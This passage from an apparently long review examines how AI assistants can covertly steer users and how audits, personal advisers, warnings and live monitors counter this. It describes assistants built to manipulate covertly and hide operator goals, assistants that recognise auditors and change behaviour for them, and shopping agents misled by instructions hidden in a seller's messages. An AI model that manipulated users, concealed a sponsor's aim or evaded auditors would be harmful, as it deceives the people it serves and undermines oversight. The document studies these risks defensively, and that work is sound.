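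Auditors who compare users have to allow for an assistant that steers them in opposite directions. The covert assistant that Velez and colleagues built argued against whatever the user already thought about basic income, so an auditor who averaged its answers across all accounts could have concluded that it was balanced. It took only about one in nine opportunities to bring up the subject, so someone who already suspected basic income would need to replay a suitable conversation 26 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it come up. That takes little effort, but an auditor with no idea of the subject would have to do the same for every topic an operator might care about.

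An operator could also try to recognise the auditor. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected an emissions test, and a shop could switch off its sales goal for accounts that ask the same question 26 times.

### What prompts and logs would add

An auditor often can't tell from the conversation alone who is responsible for a biased answer. When the assistant was told to hide its goal, Jiang and colleagues' classifiers still recognised exploitative replies about as well as before, but became almost useless at telling whether an operator's goal lay behind a recommendation. For the commercial models, the classifiers ranked a sponsored recommendation above an unsponsored one only 53 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Two human annotators judged 50 such replies and got 56 and 66 percent right.

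Training the classifiers on a mixture that included hidden goals raised the figure from 53 percent to 84 percent. But this improvement depended on examples of concealment, and an operator can invent a new style of concealment. Classifiers trained without one of the styles performed 14 to 20 points worse on it than classifiers that had trained on it.

Auditors could settle many of these cases if they had access to the operator's instructions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms make operators register their commercial goals so that auditors could look them up. But a dishonest operator might leave a goal out, so auditors would learn more by running the same model with and without the operator's instructions.

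Logs would show what happened to real customers instead of invented ones, including which customers got unusual answers. But they also contain the private conversations that people would least want a regulator or contractor to read. As a compromise, the company could run an auditor's software on its own computers and release only the counts, but the auditor would then need a way to confirm that the company had supplied all the logs.

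### Why memory makes auditing harder

An auditor who opens a new account tests the assistant without any customer history. If an assistant waits to recommend a mattress until a customer sleeps badly in the week of payday, a new account would give it no data to trigger that behavior. To detect such targeting, the auditor would need pairs of accounts with believable histories that differ in only one fact. Ten yes-or-no facts about a person allow 1,024 different profiles, and twenty allow more than a million. If the assistant steered only a few of those profiles, averaging the results across all of them would also hide the effect.

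An auditor who has a real conversation may still lack the context needed to judge it. Jiang and colleagues collected 4,226 replies that were exploitative or harmless depending on what the customer had said, and created pairs by replacing the customer's sentence with its opposite. A classifier that saw only the reply did no better than chance, while one that also read the customer's message was right 96 percent of the time. If the customer mentioned her debts three weeks ago, an auditor who reads only today's exchange lacks the same kind of context as the first classifier.

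The user, or a program on the user's side, can see more of this history than an outsider can. This is one of the better arguments for giving people their own AI adviser.

### A second AI on the user's side

Proposals for such an adviser give it several jobs, and the evidence differs for each. Several groups of 30 people used *AI Watchdog*, a working monitor, while another AI tried to steer them. The conspiracy-theory experiments also provide some support for having an adviser check claims. In those experiments, an AI that corrected another AI's false claims more than reversed the damage. But that AI did not have to work out whether there were false claims to correct. An adviser that has to find them first will miss some and dispute some true statements.

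Restoring omitted options may not require a second AI. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier tests of sponsored recommendations on twelve models, then added a user request of about twenty words for a comparison table. The sponsored-recommendation effect disappeared in all twelve, except when the sponsored product was itself harmful, a case where a comparison doesn't help. The tests measured what models recommend and involved no shoppers. A shop could also tell its assistant to refuse such requests or leave the cheapest option out of the table.

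An adviser outside the shop could get around that by putting the customer's question to a model with no sales instructions. The answer would probably be fairly steady, because in Jiang and colleagues' data a model without a goal clearly preferred one option in 96 percent of cases. If the shop's assistant recommends the voucher and the adviser's model recommends the refund, the customer at least knows to ask about the difference.

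A customer could avoid the sales pitch by having the adviser deal directly with sellers' agents. An agent doesn't get tired or embarrassed, but it can be easier to manipulate than the customer it represents. Researchers have tried this arrangement mostly in simulations. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers released in November 2025, customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer that arrived, and some were misled by fake credentials or by instructions hidden in a seller's message. In another 2025 simulation, by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, weaker models negotiated worse deals, and some buyers' agents spent more than their budget.

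### Whether the adviser deserves trust

A personal adviser would itself be an excellent tool for steering people. It would know their finances, their worries and every shop they visit, and they would trust it because its purpose is to protect them. A sponsor could buy influence over one popular adviser instead of paying for many separate shopping assistants.

One reply is to run an open model on the user's own device. *AI Watchdog* uses an open model partly for this reason, although its prototype ran on the researchers' server. Running the model locally keeps private conversations away from another company and prevents anyone from changing the model's instructions without the user's knowledge. The success of the small classifiers suggests that a laptop could handle at least the detection. But a local model keeps any bias from its training, and most users would still depend on whoever supplies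 the updates.

The adviser may also share the first model's biases. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the models favored one option so consistently, even without a sales goal, that an adviser built on the same model would usually favor it too. The user would probably mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

Using several advisers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three detectors each catch 80 percent of manipulative turns and wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest, and the user sees a warning when at least two flag the same turn. If their errors are unrelated, together they catch 90 percent of manipulative turns and wrongly flag about 3 percent of the rest. The share of warnings that are right rises from 7 percent with one detector to 24 percent with three. But the evidence so far suggests that real detectors' errors may overlap, since all four of Modzelewski and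 colleagues' judges, from three companies, got worse on the same subtle rewrites.

Independent funding addresses the sponsor's influence more directly. Britain stopped financial advisers from taking commission on new retail investment advice at the end of 2012, because an adviser paid by the seller has a reason to recommend the seller's product. An AI adviser could similarly be funded by subscriptions, a consumer organisation or the state. Subscriptions would exclude many of the people who most need help, and some users would reasonably distrust a state-funded adviser on political subjects.

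It may be more practical to design the adviser so that users don't have to trust it as much. A user has to take a warning like "this assistant is biased" on trust, but can check a list of three cheaper mattresses, with links to the shops that sell them, in a few minutes. The adviser could still leave out a fourth mattress, but a consumer group could test for such omissions by replaying the same request, which is far easier than auditing every shop.

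## Trials of warnings, training and live monitors

A one-paragraph warning before a conversation can cut an AI's effect on political opinions by about half. A program that comments during the conversation can also help, at least for half an hour. But people often resist an AI without reporting any manipulation, or notice manipulation and follow the advice anyway. Few of these trials checked whether the interventions also make people resist good advice.

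### A paragraph of warning

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before their conversation with an AI, some participants read that language models can sound confident while being inaccurate or one-sided, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. They also read that a model may present information selectively, "emphasizing one side of an issue".

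In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, such as whether to allow denser building in the participant's neighbourhood. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political topics, such as whether the country needs more emphasis on traditional family ties. Across both experiments, people who saw no warning moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 towards the AI's side. The warning reduced this movement by 48.1 percent (confidence interval 37 to 60 percent).

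Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take. This made no detectable difference, which is useful because a general warning can be given without knowing what the operator wants.

The 48 percent figure makes the warning's effect look more certain than it is. The model argued against each person's starting opinion unless that opinion was near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody argues with them, so some of the 8.4 points probably wasn't persuasion. If so, the warning removed more than 48 percent of the actual persuasion. But when Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning's effect was only about 2 points, close to the result of the larger housing experiment.

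Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points more among people who saw the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protects people specifically against political persuasion. But someone can still trust AI with recipes and spreadsheets while discounting everything it tells them about housing, including what is true. The warning's wording would not help a reader tell an honest chatbot from a manipulative one. The researchers leave to future work whether the warning also weakens persuasion in a good cause.

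### When the AI is right

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, come closest to answering that question. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that mainstream economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, which was instructed to stay truthful, then argued for the economists' view over three exchanges.

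Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favoured by the other party. Another group also read facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each side also saw a real photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

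Without a warning, people moved 1.20 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. They moved 0.93 points with the shorter warning and 0.86 with the longer one, reductions of 23 and 28 percent. The share who gave up the mistaken belief entirely was 34 percent without a warning and 22 percent with the longer one. The researchers found no clear difference between Republicans and Democrats.

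A warning can therefore make people less likely to accept a truthful correction of a false belief. The warnings cited the same executive as evidence of bias in both directions, so a warning doesn't have to be about anything the AI did in the conversation. A politician who doesn't want supporters to check a claim with ChatGPT could use this technique for free. General trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10 standard deviations with the longer warning, so stable trust is weak evidence that a warning doesn't reduce accurate persuasion.

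A fourth group read that AI systems may show bias despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". This note had no detectable effect. It presented bias as a flaw that developers try to fix, whereas the warnings that worked said the AI had a side or a reason to persuade. This suggests that people respond more to warnings about a motive than to warnings about possible error. But the two studies also differed in other ways, and nobody has compared the two general wordings in one randomized experiment.

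People who read the longer warning wrote more and argued more, but they weren't more dismissive. In the experiments that Tomaino describes, people argued less when they thought they were talking with an AI, apparently because they considered it pointless. A warning may work partly by giving people a reason to argue. It's hard to be sure, because people who are less persuaded for some other reason will also argue more.

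### Labels that name only the author

Labelling a text as AI-written gives readers no reason to suspect the motive behind it, and seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the same message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave no author.

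The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. Support rose almost exactly as much among people who saw the AI label as among people who saw no label, even though 94.6 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it. The confidence interval rules out the label reducing the rise by much more than 1.7 points. The label also didn't detectably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. However, messages with the AI label persuaded older people less than messages with the human label did.

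Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a human. But people can call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion, so Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after people saw the arguments. Their label called the AI an expert, which may have offset any prejudice against it. They also collected their data in July 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

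Labels could matter more when an AI is pretending to be a person. If 20 commenters supporting a housing estate were labelled as AI, a resident would have little reason to count them as neighbours. The policy messages did not rely on such a pretence, because an argument for paying athletes is equally sound whoever wrote it.

### Training before the conversation

Prebunking teaches people about a manipulative tactic before they meet it. In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed, by analogy with vaccination, that exposure to a weak form of a persuasive attack should help people resist a stronger one. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes two well-known applications to misinformation. In the game *Bad News*, players spread misinformation themselves. In a field experiment on YouTube, 90-second videos about manipulative techniques ran as ads, at about 5 cents a view,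 and viewers became better at identifying those techniques.

Komissarov argues that people need to experience an AI misleading them, because hearing that AI makes mistakes protects them less. Komissarov has built a course on this principle but hasn't compared its students with a control group.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 7,286 people in which training helped participants spot emotional manipulation. The training helped them tell true claims from false ones only when they were also prompted to think about accuracy.

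Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a 15-minute exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training, and tested it by measuring what people chose to do. Players first predict the next word in a text, then imitate sample answers, and finally choose which of two answers would earn the higher reward. Some examples involve persuasion, such as messages that encourage someone to lose weight. The control group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

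Each of the 274 participants then talked with one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money without naming a specific cause, and the third recommended hotels, some of which it marked as "Featured". Training lowered the odds of doing what the agent wanted by 42 percent. For example, if half of the untrained people agreed, about 37 percent of the trained people would. The confidence interval for the reduction is 4 to 65 percent, so the true benefit could be very small. Participants knew that no real money was involved.

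In each of the three scenarios, including the charity appeal, fewer trained than untrained people agreed. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a limitation, but they also see signs of discernment. Among those who agreed to pay, trained people gave more to the charity than untrained people did ($72 against $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 against $61). This evidence is weak because few people paid and the training affected who did.

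The exercise raised people's scores on a questionnaire about understanding AI, but the higher scores didn't account for their greater resistance. Perhaps the exercise worked by making people briefly suspicious. A follow-up a month later would help test this, since suspicion should fade sooner than understanding, but the researchers didn't run one.

### DISARM and its inside knowledge

Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that comments on a conversation as it happens. In their experiment, 488 people asked an AI for advice on everyday questions, and the AI covertly steered them towards a harmful belief. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

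After the AI's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on the reply to highlight the relevant phrase and see the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label counted the tactics used so far.

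People without DISARM moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief, and people with it moved 3.3, which is 78 percent less. The 12-point difference is more reliable than the percentage, because the software had offered people topics on which they gave low ratings, and such ratings tend to rise a little when people repeat them, even without persuasion.

Before writing each reply, the AI made a plan that committed it to at most one tactic and one hidden aim. DISARM took its flags from this plan, not from an analysis of the reply. Smith and colleagues had first tried to detect the tactics from the text. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs barely better than chance. The 78 percent is therefore what a monitor might achieve if it had access to the manipulator's plans. An independent monitor wouldn't have that access,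 although a developer could perhaps supply something similar.

Part of the effect may also come from how people answer surveys. Participants who have just read that the assistant is pushing them to take bigger risks may understate their agreement with a statement in favour of risk, to avoid looking gullible. Smith and colleagues tested all the features together, so the first notice may have produced much of the effect. This is plausible because Orchinik and Rand found that telling people which side the AI would argue added nothing to the effect of a general warning.

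Every participant also talked with a manipulative AI. The experiment can't show what DISARM would do to someone whose assistant was giving good advice.

### A monitor that had to guess

The monitor in *AI Watchdog* used only the text. It appeared as a cartoon dog beside the chat. When its detector found what looked like a dark pattern, the dog barked, named the pattern and asked the user a question about the exchange. One group of participants could dismiss the question, while another had to type an answer before continuing. Two other groups did not have the dog but read a briefing on the five dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also practised writing a manipulative message. Each group had 30 people.

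| Help given | Scripted manipulative messages that people flagged | Decisions that went the AI's way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing practice | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written answer | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning clearly reduced how often people followed the AI, changing roughly two decisions in ten. The effect was most visible when people chose between two real hotels and the AI favoured the one with the higher price and lower Google rating. Of the 30 people without help, 15 (50 percent) chose that hotel, compared with 4 of the 30 (13 percent) who had the dismissible warning.

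The researchers had expected the written answer to give the most protection, because making people commit to a judgement had reduced overreliance on AI in simpler tasks, but it added no detectable protection. Writing may have distracted people from the decision, or they may have typed anything to get past the box, since the software accepted any answer. The nine-point gap between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that writing did harm. The briefings may also have helped, but a 12-point difference is hard to establish with groups this small.

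### Recognising manipulation and resisting it

Most people in every group flagged none of the scripted messages. The dismissible warning changed people's choices but did not make them noticeably more likely to flag anything. People who received briefings flagged more messages, but their choices did not clearly change, and chance could explain the differences in flagging.

This may be partly because people saw no need to flag a message that a warning had just pointed out. But that doesn't easily explain the survey afterwards, in which people rated how present dark patterns had been from 1 to 7. Those with the dismissible warning gave an average rating of 3.1, slightly below the 3.5 from people who had no help.

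DISARM improved both recognition and resistance, but recognition improved more. Trust in the AI's good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, while people's intention to act on its advice fell by less. Even when users could see the tags, they did not resist in 40.5 percent of their messages, and they challenged the AI's motives in fewer than 5 percent. They disputed what it said much more often, for instance by asking for evidence or explaining why the advice didn't suit them.

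It makes sense that noticing the bias and choosing well don't always go together. A traveller who hears a bark and decides to compare the hotels' ratings doesn't need to know that the AI described one of them more warmly. And as with the mattress, someone who notices the bias still has to find out which option is better.

In the dog experiment, the briefings look most helpful when measured by the number of flags, but the dismissible warning looks most helpful when measured by people's decisions. Much of the evidence for prebunking comes from tests of recognition rather than decisions, so it may favour the wrong kind of training.

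However, a person who can't tell which advice is manipulative, and has no outside information to check it against, can resist only by discounting all of it, including the honest advice. The dog experiment included some choices after honest messages. Comparing those choices across the groups would show whether the warning made people more discerning or just more contrary, but the published compliance rates cover only the choices that followed scripted manipulation.

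### Why warnings worked where shopping labels failed

In the bookshop experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label together didn't clearly reduce sponsored choices, but they may have worked better than they seemed to. They removed about a sixth of the persuasive chatbot's effect, and the confidence interval extends to a reduction of 44 percent, which is within the range that Orchinik and Rand found for their warning. Salvi and colleagues had chosen groups of 400 people to detect differences of about 10 percentage points. They would have needed about 1,200 people per group to reliably detect the 5.7 points they observed.

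If the difference is real, the wording may explain it. The label marked a product, whereas the political warnings described how an AI selects and slants what it tells people. The label also didn't cover some of the persuasion, because the caveats that best predicted sponsored choices were attached to the unlabelled books.

People may also need another basis for their decision if they stop trusting a chatbot. A voter can keep the opinion they already had, but a reader has to choose some book, and the chatbot was the main source of information about all of them. The hotel choice in the dog experiment fits this explanation because, although it was also a kind of shopping, participants could look up prices and ratings themselves.

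Finally, a scale can show a partial effect that a single choice hides. Suppose a reader slightly prefers another book, but the chatbot's push towards the sponsored one is four times as strong as that preference. A warning that halves the push won't change the reader's choice, because the remaining push is still stronger than the preference. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same warning would look very effective.

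An extended version of the bookshop experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would randomly give shoppers no notice, a "Sponsored" label, or a warning that the assistant may undersell the other books. A random half of the shoppers would also pick a favourite from plain descriptions before the chat. Everyone would rate several books as well as choosing one.

If the wording makes the difference, the warning should work better than the label whether or not people had a favourite. If people need an alternative in mind, both notices should work mainly for those who had a favourite. If the choice of measure makes the difference, the notices should lower the ratings of sponsored books without changing many choices. More than one of these explanations could be true. Adding an assistant with no sponsor would show whether the warning also puts people off good recommendations.

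### False alarms, fatigue and distrust

The dismissible warning helped even though about a third of the warnings were false alarms. Manipulation is presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so most warnings there would be false alarms.

If someone reads ten AI messages a day and 1 percent of them are manipulative, a detector that catches 80 percent of the manipulative messages and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest would produce about one false alarm a day and one correct warning every 12 or 13 days. The person might well be ignoring the warnings by the time one was correct.

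Research on computer security warnings, which *AI Watchdog* cites, gives some reason to expect this. Repeated warnings lose their effect, although changing their appearance slows the decline. People also disregard warnings more in the middle of a task than at a quieter moment. Smith and colleagues found similar problems when they interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of DISARM. A panel that stayed open beside the chat went mostly unused, and people described the amount of information as overwhelming. The final version therefore interrupts once and leaves further information for people to open themselves.

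A general warning can't falsely flag a particular message, but it may reduce the influence of good advice along with bad. Suppose one conversation in 20 is manipulative and the warning halves the AI's influence in all of them. The warning then does more good than harm only if a manipulative conversation does more than 19 times as much harm as an honest one does good. That may be true of scams, but it's unlikely for most everyday advice. It would make more sense to show such warnings where manipulation is more likely or more harmful, such as when a sponsored agent opens a chat or a voter asks about a candidate.

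The effect on trust in AI generally is unclear. In Fan and colleagues' study, trust fell by similar amounts after the exercise and after the history video. Trust also fell in both groups of the DISARM experiment, but Smith and colleagues measured it after telling participants that the AI had been manipulating all of them. The belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell more among people who used DISARM, but the groups did not clearly differ on the other three general questions.

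None of these trials followed people beyond a single session. The basic-income experiment lasted eight weeks, but all its participants had read a warning that they might encounter persuasive information. Without an unwarned group, it could not show whether the warning still made a difference in the second month.

Smith and colleagues are also concerned that a monitor might reassure people that it is safe to keep talking with a manipulative assistant, when they would do better to switch to another. Their experiment couldn't measure how many people would leave, because everyone had to send at least seven messages.
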